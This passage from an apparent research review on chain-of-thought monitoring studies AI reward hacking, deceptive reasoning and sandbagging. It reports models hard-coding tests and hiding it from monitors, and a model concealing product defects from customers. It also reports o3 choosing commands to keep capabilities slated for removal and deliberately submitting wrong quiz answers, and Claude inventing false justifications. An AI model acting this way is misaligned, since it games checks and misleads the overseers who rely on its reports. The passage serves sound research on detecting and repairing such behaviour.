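All of these results come from choosing among solutions written by a fixed model, which Lightman and colleagues did not train with reinforcement learning. They still conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a safer method also improves performance, and call it inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. The performance claim is well supported for choosing among maths solutions. The study did not test the safety claim, since no model in it could have learned to please the grader.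 OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* acknowledges that it is unknown how far the results generalize beyond maths.

The process reward model also made mistakes that training could have reinforced. In one probability problem, it accepted a solution that counted five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour when there were ten.

### Whether learning requires step rewards

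A label on each step locates the mistake, so one would expect a model to learn from fewer examples. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the advantage is limited under certain conditions. Their method takes recorded runs labelled only with a total reward, finds the step rewards that best fit those totals, and gives them to an ordinary learning algorithm. For a task with $H$ steps and $n$ recorded runs, the error in estimating how well a new strategy would do is at most on the order of

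$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new strategy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded runs did. Because the error grows only as a power of $H$, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision.

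The theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that one of the candidate reward functions is correct, and that the current state contains everything from the past that matters. The theorem is most useful when many different histories lead to the same state.

That is rarely the case for a language model writing token by token, because its state is the entire text so far. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, which were made at random in the recorded runs, and the new strategy always picks the first option. $C$ is 2 if the state leaves out earlier choices, but $2^{20}$, or more than a million, if it includes all of them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level models, coverage of states and actions essentially becomes coverage of whole runs.

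Ren and Xie (2026) make the comparison more precise in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They show that when a run's reward is the sum of its step rewards, the number of runs needed with outcome labels grows as $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps, compared with a known minimum of order $H^3$ for step labels. With ten steps, the difference is roughly tenfold. But if a run earns reward only when every step succeeds, as in a proof that one error would ruin, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with $H$ in the worst case. For 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner could need more than 260,000 runs to get within an eighth of the best possible success rate.

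These results concern learning from a fixed set of runs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect new runs as they learn. It also finds that outcome labels are efficient in many problems but exponentially worse in some.

Jia and colleagues also show how to derive step rewards from outcomes, without anyone judging whether each step is correct. They use the advantage of a step, which is the expected final reward after taking the step minus the expected final reward before it. If a step raises the chance of success from 40% to 70%, its advantage is 0.3. Rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best strategy as rewarding the outcome.

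The same strategy would also be best when the outcome reward has a flaw. In the working-days example, deciding to hard-code the five expected numbers raises the chance of passing from 60% to 100%, so that step earns a reward of 0.4. A developer who derives process rewards from a flawed test suite therefore still rewards the hack.

### Training a small model on step rewards

Palandye and colleagues compared rewards by training the model that writes the solutions, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with group relative policy optimization, changing only the reward. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems but checked whether the reasoning was valid (free of contradictions and unsupported jumps) on only 45 of them.

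| Training reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | Not reported |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although the abstract states that step rewards make reasoning more valid. The model trained on steps alone also wrote the longest solutions, which differed from the reference length by about 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the model trained on answers. Some of these solutions repeated steps or strayed from the correct calculation before returning to it.

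The reward formula may have encouraged this. If three of four steps are correct, the reward is 0.75. Adding two more steps that the checker accepts raises it to 0.83, and the length penalty applies only above 1.5 times the reference length, which would be six steps here. But padding cannot be the whole explanation, because the model trained on steps alone also had the lowest share of correct steps, 64% compared with 77% for the model trained on answers. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a difference of 18 percentage points in validity is only eight of the 45 problems. The experiment suggests that grading steps can help a small model reach right answers, but it gives no reason to expect that step rewards alone make reasoning more readable.

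### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first widely used reasoning model, describes almost the opposite approach. For maths, coding and logic, DeepSeek used fixed rules to check the final answer and the format. It avoided neural reward models, whether they graded outcomes or steps, because they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them took extra computation and complicated the process.

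DeepSeek tried process reward models early on but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons given in the original report: general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps, graders struggle to tell whether each step is right, and DeepSeek considered reward hacking inevitable once a model did the judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, describes the typical hack as writing incorrect steps that look correct to the reward model.

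Rewarding answers raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. This shows that strong reasoning does not require step grading. It does not show that step grading would have done worse, because DeepSeek did not report an equally large run with a process reward model.

The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for the final R1 model DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also used a safety reward model that evaluated both the reasoning and the answer, so it still rewarded some properties of the chain of thought despite its objection to process reward models.

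### Step rewards for agents that use tools

In a maths problem, the reasoning steps are the only actions. An agent also makes tool calls, and a grader can score each call without reading the chain of thought. Researchers call rewards for either reasoning steps or tool calls process rewards, but only rewards that depend on the reasoning text put direct training pressure on it. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) includes both kinds. One of its comparison agents earns reward for choosing valid tools and giving them valid arguments, while another also earns reward for a coherent breakdown of the task.

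Long tasks give developers a practical reason to reward individual tool calls. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that ToolRL, an earlier study of tool use, found that rewarding only the final result gave agents too little information to improve their choice of tools. Uesato and colleagues argue on safety grounds that an agent has no incentive to manipulate future feedback if people judge each action when the agent takes it and the reward for that action does not depend on what happens later.

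But grading an agent's steps is harder than grading arithmetic. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that reward models for reasoning usually assume the model is only writing text, whereas an agent's environment can respond unpredictably. To measure the difficulty, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 agent runs for *AgentProcessBench* and had experts label all 8,509 steps. A step received +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful, which included breaking a rule. After a mistake, later steps that depended on it also received −1 until the agent corrected it.

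In successful runs, 4% to 14% of the steps were wrong, depending on the task type, and in failed runs, 26% to 64% of the steps were correct. Outcome supervision would therefore reinforce some bad steps and discourage many good ones. Fan and colleagues also improved best-of-N selection by combining step scores with outcome scores.

The language models that Fan and colleagues tested as graders were too generous overall and often confused exploration with error. Pairs of human experts agreed on 89% of the steps, but three leading models agreed with the final human labels on only 67% to 72%. If graders like these supplied the training reward, an agent might learn to avoid reasonable exploration. The neutral label is meant to prevent that. A similar problem arises when an agent considers a forbidden option and rejects it.

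### Why the results do not carry over to forbidden thoughts

A model solving a maths problem usually reads its earlier steps when it writes the later ones. If training makes it more likely to write, correctly, that the man uses 6 masks a day, the next calculation starts from the right number and the answer is more likely to be right. Process supervision therefore pushes both the text and the computation towards the correct answer, as does the reward for the final answer.

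A ban on certain thoughts lacks this connection, unless the agent has to write out the plan to carry it out. An agent that hard-codes the five numbers can leave out the sentence describing the trick and submit the same code, which the reward for passing the tests still favours.

Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome supervision to agree more closely in maths than elsewhere, because wrong steps in maths usually lead to a wrong answer, whereas in other settings bad behaviour can raise the score. Their example is an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting higher satisfaction. They also warned that written reasoning may not represent the model's internal reasoning, particularly where deception is possible.

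Even in maths, the text of a reasoning step may not match the computation. In the face-mask solution, the multiplication was right but the phrase about two days in a day was nonsense, so the model could satisfy a human grader by correcting only the phrase. That edit would be harmless because the calculation was correct, but the same kind of edit is obfuscation when the calculation is a hack.

Grading steps for correctness would not enforce a ban on thinking about cheating. The statement "hard-coding the five numbers would pass the tests" is correct, so a grader that only looks for errors would not mark it down, whether the agent goes on to cheat or rejects the idea. A developer who wants to discourage the thought has to penalize its content instead. The grader can then check that the thought is missing from the text, but it cannot check that the plan is missing from the agent's computation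 in the way it could check arithmetic.

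## Experiments that penalize forbidden reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing reasoning about misbehaviour can lead a model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. Anwar and colleagues tested their theory of monitorability by applying such a penalty to small models on three tasks, then looked for a reward that would keep the reasoning informative.

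### Three tasks with flawed grading

The coding task uses MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. The model saw two of the tests and earned a reward of 1 for passing both. Anwar and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it passed the two visible tests but failed the third. An ordinary bug can also meet that definition, and models trained on all three tests still had a hacking rate of 7%. To ensure that the model would sometimes special-case the tests, the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of such code, with no reasoning attached.

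In the maths task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The task used problems that a small Llama model solved in less than a tenth of its tries, and the instructions hinted that negative answers would earn more reward. The remaining task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. A translation earned reward if it compiled, so a trivial statement that ignored the original also passed. A separate language model judged which translations were faithful.

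The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The monitor, a model of the same size, read the problem and the chain of thought but not the output. In the coding task, it added 1 to the reward if it detected no intention to hack and subtracted 1 if it did. A hack therefore earned a total of 2 if the chain of thought did not reveal the intention to the monitor, and 0 if it did. An honest program that failed the tests earned 1.

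### What the penalty changed

The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps. Correct results are programs that pass all three tests, right answers in maths, and faithful translations that compile.

| Task | Reward | Hacks | Correct results | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| Maths | Task only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
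| Maths | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

On the coding task, the penalty reduced hacking for about the first 400 steps, then hacking returned once the model had learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted. The final model still hacked less and wrote more correct programs than one trained without the penalty, but a developer who looked only at the monitor's flags would have seen a far larger improvement. The monitor's accuracy was 28.5%, almost exactly the share of runs that were not hacks, so it did about as well as a monitor that cleared every run.

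Without the penalty, the monitor's accuracy was 92.5%, lower than the 95.7% it would have reached by flagging every run. Its instructions were to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of hacking, and the reasoning was thin. A language model gave the reasoning 0.8 out of 4 for how completely it led to the output. Anwar and colleagues estimated that the reasoning carried almost no information about the code with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore seems to have made already uninformative reasoning look innocent instead of suspicious.

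In maths and Lean, the monitor did badly even when its verdict had no effect on the reward. The models wrote what looked like genuine work, including correct intermediate steps, and then submitted the hack. The penalty made the monitor even less accurate. It barely reduced hacking in maths, and in Lean the final hacking rate was higher with the penalty than without it. Google's Gemma-4-12B gave a similar result in Lean, where hacking ended at 83% without the penalty and 98% with it.

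The obfuscated reasoning was easy to read, with legibility scores close to the maximum of 4 in every setting. In maths, the penalty raised the completeness score from 2.1 to 3.3, while the monitor's accuracy fell to 6%. Length did not reveal the obfuscation either, since the coding models trained with the penalty wrote longer chains of thought than those trained with any other reward.

Anwar and colleagues got better results from a variant of the experiment that replaced the maths monitor with a Llama model, using new instructions that described the flaw in the grader and required clear evidence of intent. The monitor's false-alarm rate on a calibration set fell from 53% to 13%. In two of three training runs with this monitor, hacking stayed low and the trained model gave about as many right answers as one trained on a correct grader. In the third, the trained model hacked almost every problem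 and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. A reasoning penalty can therefore work, but not reliably. A developer who can describe the flaw this precisely could also usually fix the grader instead.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and Engels (2026) penalized Qwen3-4B when a monitor detected reward hacking and found a related trade-off. Monitors that leaked more learning signal to the model suppressed hacking better, but the model evaded them more often. Even highly accurate monitors had systematic flaws that the model learned to exploit. In two other settings, a medical chat where the model could flatter the user and a biography task where it could invent facts, some interventions reduced hacking to its level before training. Including easier problems also reduced hacking, as one would expect if models hack mainly when honest work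 is unlikely to succeed.

The numbers from these experiments cannot be used to predict how often obfuscation would develop in a commercial model. The models were small and answered short, self-contained problems, and the results for each setting come from two or three training runs. Anwar and colleagues also planted the flaw in the maths task and used fine-tuning or hints to make sure the models would find the hacks, so their results show what training can do when a hack is easy to find.

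### A reward for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent obfuscation by adding another reward, based on the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. It is high when the chain of thought makes the output easier to predict. The new reward reuses the group of tries that the training method already samples, 16 per problem in their experiments. For try $i$, with problem $x$, reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, the estimate is

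$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model itself gives to the output. The first term uses the reasoning that actually preceded the output. The second swaps in the reasoning from every try in the group, including the original, and averages the probabilities.

In the working-days task, the model might state in its reasoning on one try the five dates it will hard-code. The resulting program might have a probability of 0.9 after that reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 chains of thought. The average is 0.15, so the estimate is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.15, or about 1.79. If the model instead describes a general algorithm in its reasoning, and the hard-coded program is equally probable after every chain of thought in the group, the estimate is 0. The highest possible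 estimate with 16 tries is about 2.77.

Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the number of output tokens to avoid encouraging long outputs, then multiply by a constant and cap the result. In the coding task the constant was 20 and the cap 0.5, so a 100-token program with an estimate of 1.79 would score about 0.36.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the plan is good or bad, so an announced hack can earn as much from it as an honest plan. Anwar and colleagues therefore kept the monitor's penalty and added the new reward to it. On the coding task, an honest solution with informative reasoning satisfies every part of the combined reward. If it passes the visible tests 70% of the time, it can earn up to 0.7 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.2, while a silent hack that earns nothing from the new reward gets 2.

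They also tried a reward that needs true labels. It adds 1 when the monitor's verdict is right and subtracts 1 when the verdict is wrong. The next table compares training with each of the two rewards, added to the task and monitor rewards, to training on a correct grader with no monitor.

| Training | Coding: hacks | Coding: correct | Maths: hacks | Maths: correct | Lean: hacks | Lean: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
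| Mutual-information reward added | 11.9% | 71.2% | 1.3% | 19.0% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| True-label reward added | 5.5% | 79.3% | 0.7% | 25.6% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| Correct grader only | 7.0% | 78.3% | 2.6% | 23.6% | 7.2% | 34.1% |

Both additions greatly reduced hacking. The true-label reward works almost like an action penalty. If the monitor misses a hack in the coding task, its verdict adds 1 to the reward and its error subtracts 1. If it catches the hack, the signs reverse. The sum is 0 either way, so hiding a hack gains nothing, while an honest run that the monitor clears receives 2. But a developer who has true labels can use them to grade the output directly, which works about as well (last row).

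The mutual-information reward is more useful in practice because it doesn't need those labels. Training with it reduced capability somewhat, giving fewer correct results than training with the correct grader on all three tasks. It also required tuning. At one setting, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple reasoning and degenerate outputs that scored well on mutual information but often contained no working code, including hacks.

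In the main maths runs, hacking never became established, even though a silent hack should still have earned more reward than honest work, which rarely succeeded, because the cap was only 0.1. The reward may have shaped the early updates, while silent hacks were still rare. That protection could be fragile, because with a slightly different multiplier, hacking began in one of three runs after about 750 steps.

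A model could easily raise mutual information by copying its output into the chain of thought. After training with the new reward, 53% of the chains of thought on the Lean task contained the complete output. Anwar and colleagues interpret these copies mostly as drafts, because the model sometimes revised them before answering. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points on every task. Anwar and colleagues also trained a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with instructions that explained the reward. It copied its answers more often, but openly tried to exploit the reward in only about 1% of runs.

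A bigger weakness is that the model scores its own reasoning, so a code that only the model understands would count as informative. Anwar and colleagues looked for such codes in the equation task, where the model earned reward for misleading the monitor. With the mutual-information reward added, the model stopped misleading the monitor in one of five runs and continued with partial success in three. In the fifth, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning that the monitor could not interpret, but it could no longer solve the equations reliably. More capable models might write such reasoning and still solve the equations reliably.

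### Repairing a model that hides its hacks

A developer may discover obfuscation only after training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested whether further training could reverse it. They trained three models on the coding task with the reasoning penalty and chose the one that hacked most. On 192 problems not used in training, it hacked in 86.3% of runs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks.

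The repair, which uses no task reward, monitor or labels, consists mainly of the mutual-information reward with two changes. First, attempts above the 75th percentile within each group all receive the same score, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest reasoning even clearer, and training concentrates on the rest. Second, an added term limits how much the model can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. Existing reasoning therefore has to keep roughly its old meaning, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

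The limit applies to the $\chi^2$ divergence between the outputs of the model being repaired, $\pi_\theta$, and those of the damaged model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\sum_o \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(o \mid x, z) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x, z)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x, z)}$$

If a chain of thought could lead to only two programs and the damaged model wrote each half the time, changing those rates to 80% and 20% would give a divergence of 0.36. This is just within the average budget of 0.4 that Anwar and colleagues used for the coding model.

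| Training | Hacks | Correct programs | Share of hacks caught | False alarms | Mean length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 tokens |
| Full repair | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 tokens |
| No limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 tokens |
| No focus on the least informative tries | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 182 tokens |
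| Reward for length only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 tokens |

Out of 100 runs, the damaged model produced about 85 hacks that the monitor missed, and the repaired model produced about 17. Most of that improvement came from the repaired model hacking less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of its hacks. The repair also raised the share of programs that failed even the visible tests from 2.5% to about 25%.

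The version without the limit on changed outputs hacked least, and the monitor caught the largest share of its hacks. But more than two thirds of its programs failed the visible tests, and many hacks had turned into ordinary wrong answers, so detection rates need to be read alongside performance. Without the focus on the least informative tries, results varied more between runs and the monitor raised more false alarms.

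Rewarding length alone made the reasoning as long as the full repair did, but the monitor still caught only 3.9% of hacks. When Anwar and colleagues compared only chains of thought between 61 and 150 tokens long, the monitor caught 2.1% of hacks before the repair and 32.0% after. Its catch rate also rose from 1.4% to 42.4% among programs that check for the inputs of the visible tests, the damaged model's usual hack, so the repaired model hadn't simply switched to types of hack that were easier to catch.

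Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways monitorability can improve. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its reasoning now describes what it does. In replacement, both the reasoning and the behaviour change. In one of their problems, the model must write a function that converts degrees to radians. The damaged model gave the correct formula in its reasoning, but its code returned stored answers for the two visible tests. After the repair, one version of the model submitted a similar hack but stated in its reasoning that it would handle only those two cases, which is an example of revelation. Another version wrote a correct function, which is an example of replacement.

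To find out how the repair had increased the number of correct programs, Anwar and colleagues swapped chains of thought between the two models. The damaged model wrote correct programs for 12.0% of problems using its own reasoning and 47.6% using the repaired model's, close to the repaired model's own 48.2%. The damaged model could already turn good reasoning into good code, and the repair made it produce that reasoning more often. Their explanation is that the reasoning penalty had made openly described hacks hard for the model to produce but left it able to produce honest solutions. If so, repairing a model that had also lost that ability might make it open about its hacks without improving its behavior.

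They also repaired a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to conceal product defects from customers. Its training documents described a chain-of-thought monitor and a threat of shutdown, but nobody had penalized its reasoning. The repair reduced outright denials of defects from 55.6% to 24.5% and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. This is encouraging because the model was larger and its obfuscation had a different cause.

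Neither test shows whether the improvement would last if the developer resumed the original training, a question Anwar and colleagues also raise. They expect the method to require a lot of compute for agents, because it has to score many alternative continuations of a long run.

### Penalties on length

Developers also penalize reasoning for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour. Long chains of thought use a lot of compute, so a developer may reduce the reward for long responses. This penalizes reasoning because a model can lower the penalty by leaving out reasoning while giving the same answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, finds that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable, which suggests that shortening them makes models harder to monitor.

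Anwar and colleagues measured that drawback by training GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for length. The penalty applied only when every response in a group was correct. It was zero up to the median length and rose linearly to 1 for the longest response. In a group with a median of 300 tokens and a maximum of 500, a correct response of 400 tokens would receive a reward of 0.5.

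After 200 steps, the median chain of thought on questions from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science problems, had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, a language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3%. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy fell much further, from 77.9% to 58.8%.

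Compression can remove useful checks from a model's reasoning. One AIME problem required counting the points in an interval where a function is zero, then adding the number of those points where its graph is tangent to the axis. The compressed model applied a general rule of ten zeros to a part of the count that has only nine, so it answered 150 instead of 149. The repaired model checked that part separately and got it right. On a multiple-choice question, the compressed model picked the correct option but noted only that many of the others were false, whereas the repaired model checked each one. The missing checks did not affect the answer, but they would have helped a reader verify it.

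With a divergence budget of 1, the repair recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in reasoning length. On AIME, it recovered 23.6% of the lost score and kept 72.5% of the reduction, and accuracy rose to 64.2%. Longer reasoning may explain much of the AIME improvement, since rewarding length alone worked about as well. Removing the limit on changed outputs again made results worse. GPQA-Diamond accuracy fell to 27.4%, the average chain of thought grew to 1,931 tokens, and the monitorability score was lower than with the limit.

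These scores measure how complete and readable the reasoning looks. In the earlier maths task, reasoning that hid hacks also scored well on both measures, so the compression experiment does not show how many hacks a monitor would miss. It does suggest that a length penalty can remove useful steps from the text even when the developer is not trying to influence what the model thinks about.

Compression might also affect controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought when instructed. The original model followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 3.2% of the time, and the compressed model 9.1%. Shorter text has fewer chances to break a rule, which could explain much of the increase, but after an adjustment for length the compressed model still complied 6.1% of the time. The repair made no meaningful difference.

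However, longer reasoning is not always more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that allowing more text during training can reduce the gains in monitorability even when performance improves. In the coding experiment, the longest chains of thought were among the most misleading. Removing a length penalty leaves room for useful reasoning, but developers still have to check whether the reasoning matches the output.

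### Training on safe reasoning

Safety training offers more favourable evidence for correcting what a model writes in its chain of thought. Models are usually trained to imitate example responses. *AdvChain* (2025) describes each training example as containing a harmful request, a chain of thought that identifies the risk and justifies a refusal, and a safe final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the approach to deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches models to reason about written safety specifications. Later datasets such as SafeChain and STAR-1 took a similar approach.

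Many of these datasets take their reasoning from a larger model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instead instructs the model being trained to refuse harmful requests, then trains it on the reasoning it produces. For harmless requests, the method samples the model's ordinary responses. The training text then resembles what the model would normally write, which is meant to improve safety without losing the abilities gained from reasoning training.

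Imitation training creates different incentives from the hacking experiments, where the task reward favoured the hack and the penalty favoured hiding it. Nothing in imitation training rewards a harmful answer, and both the reasoning and the answer in each example point towards refusal. The model also learns from fixed examples instead of trying many phrasings until a monitor accepts one. Such training can therefore change behaviour without the same pressure to hide reasoning. That advantage may disappear if a developer later rewards the model for a task where unsafe conduct raises the score.

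When an answer is obviously harmful, an evaluator can judge it without reading the reasoning, so safe-sounding reasoning cannot hide the failure. But a lower rate of harmful answers does not show whether the remaining ones can still be predicted from the reasoning. To test for silent misbehaviour, a researcher would have to count how many harmful answers follow reasoning that appears safe, before and after the training.

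According to *RAPO* (2026), this mismatch can arise because a single sentence of safety judgement has too little influence on the answer. A model may briefly note that a request is unsafe and then comply anyway, especially when the request is complex and the rest of the reasoning is long. By contrast, the 2025 survey mentions research in which training on simple reasoning gave comparable safety performance. The two findings are compatible if short reasoning is enough for plain requests but not for elaborate attacks. In either case, a safety sentence in the reasoning is weak evidence that the answer is safe.

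Anwar and colleagues measured the connection between reasoning and safety more directly, though they trained for informative reasoning instead of supplying safe examples. They used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A monitor read part of the chain of thought and predicted whether the answer would be safe. After training, the monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, and the share of unsafe answers fell from 25.7% to 19.0%. The monitor also improved on two other sets of harmful requests, but on one of them the model gave slightly more unsafe answers, so researchers need to measure safety and the informativeness of reasoning separately.

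An agent can also reason correctly and then act differently. Anwar and colleagues relay examples from Schoen and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o3 model after training intended to stop it from acting covertly. In one task, o3 had to select random strings for training that would remove some of its capabilities. It correctly identified the random strings in its reasoning, but in its tool call it selected readable commands intended to preserve the capabilities. In another, it correctly answered all ten quiz questions in its reasoning, then submitted only five answers and changed two of them to wrong ones. These are individual transcripts, so they do not show that the training caused the mismatch or how common it was. A monitor that compared the reasoning with the tool call could have caught the first case, while one that read only the reasoning would have seen only the correct choice.

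## Experiments that penalize only outputs and actions

The models in the coding, maths and Lean experiments learned to write misleading reasoning because their reward depended on a monitor's verdict on that reasoning. A developer can remove this incentive by hiding the chain of thought from every grader and penalizing only outputs and actions. Even then, the reasoning can become less informative, and a model's reasons for avoiding the penalty may not apply outside training.

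### How a penalty on outputs reaches the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways spillover occurs. In the first, which Korbak and colleagues expected, a model that learns to make its outputs look harmless may also make its reasoning look harmless, because the same weights produce both.

Penalizing only outputs can also change the reasoning, because each token depends on the tokens before it. Harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely, so it tends to appear in runs that avoid the penalty, and training reinforces it. Suppose the working-days agent hard-codes the five dates, and the developer subtracts 0.8 from the reward whenever a grader that reads only the code detects this. If the agent describes the trick in its reasoning, it tends to add a code comment that reveals it, and the grader detects 80% of these hacks.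 If the reasoning calls the dates a shortcut for common inputs, the comment does too, and the grader detects only 30%. With these invented numbers, the average reward is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 for the openly described hack, 0.76 for the disguised one and 0.60 for honest work. Training therefore favours the disguised reasoning, although the grader never sees it.

Early experiments on spillover used Qwen3-4B on puzzles with a deliberately wrong target answer. To pass, the model had to read the target from the checking program or alter the program. When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost disappeared from the chain of thought too. The model still read the answer from a variable with that name and passed as often as before. In another version, a language model penalized explanations that mentioned reading the checking program. Such mentions became rarer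 in both the output and the reasoning, and the pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. Qwen3-4B often wrote that it couldn't read the program while reading it in the same turn.

These penalties count as action penalties because they did not apply to the chain of thought, but they targeted what the model wrote about its actions. The language model that graded the explanations was never given the commands. A penalty on the command that read the answer would have made cheating itself less rewarding. The experiments are therefore most relevant to developers who reward summaries, explanations or code comments for looking good.

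*Output Supervision* introduces a mitigation for each route and reports a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning a gain in monitorability or task performance without a loss in the other. A developer can block the first route by training one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so that updates to the output model don't change the reasoning model. In the early experiments, this arrangement sometimes kept the penalized word in the reasoning, but the results varied widely between runs.

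Using separate models for reasoning and output doesn't block the second route if the reasoning model still gets more reward when the output looks harmless. A developer could instead exclude the reasoning tokens from the output penalty and reward them only for the task result. In the example, candid and disguised reasoning would then both get a reward of 1. But reasoning that leads to honest work would still get only 0.60, so the penalty could discourage hacking only through the output tokens.

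### Silent hacks without a penalty on reasoning

A model may also leave hacks out of its reasoning when no penalty encourages it. In 2025, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions. The prompt contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a fragment of grading code, and the model earned reward for choosing that answer. It learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the environments, its chain of thought mentioned the hack less than 2% of the time.

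The reasoning often contained a false justification instead. One question asked which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long explanation of why fish was correct without mentioning the hint. In another example, it reasoned its way to the right answer and then switched to the rewarded one without explanation. A monitor might notice such a switch, so the 2% figure measures how often the model admitted the hack, not how often a monitor could have caught it.

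Before any training on these flaws, Anthropic had also measured how often models mention the hints they use. It compared answers with and without a hint to confirm that the hint had influenced the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the prompt described the hint as information from unauthorized access, or was similarly concerning, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions.

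Anthropic then tested whether training on harder problems would help by making the model rely more on its reasoning. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding only outcomes. The rate of mentioning hints at first rose in relative terms by 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, so the model still usually left hints unmentioned even though its reasoning was not graded.

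Anthropic points out that none of these questions was hard enough to require a chain of thought, so a hack that requires a written plan might be much easier to see. The results also cover only two models, both from early 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 88% of cases, including 55.4% in which they did not acknowledge it in the answer. They acknowledged it only in the answer in 0.5% of cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. The models and tests differ too much for this to establish a trend, but it does show that models trained on outcomes are not always silent about hints, and that a monitor limited to final answers can miss many acknowledgments.

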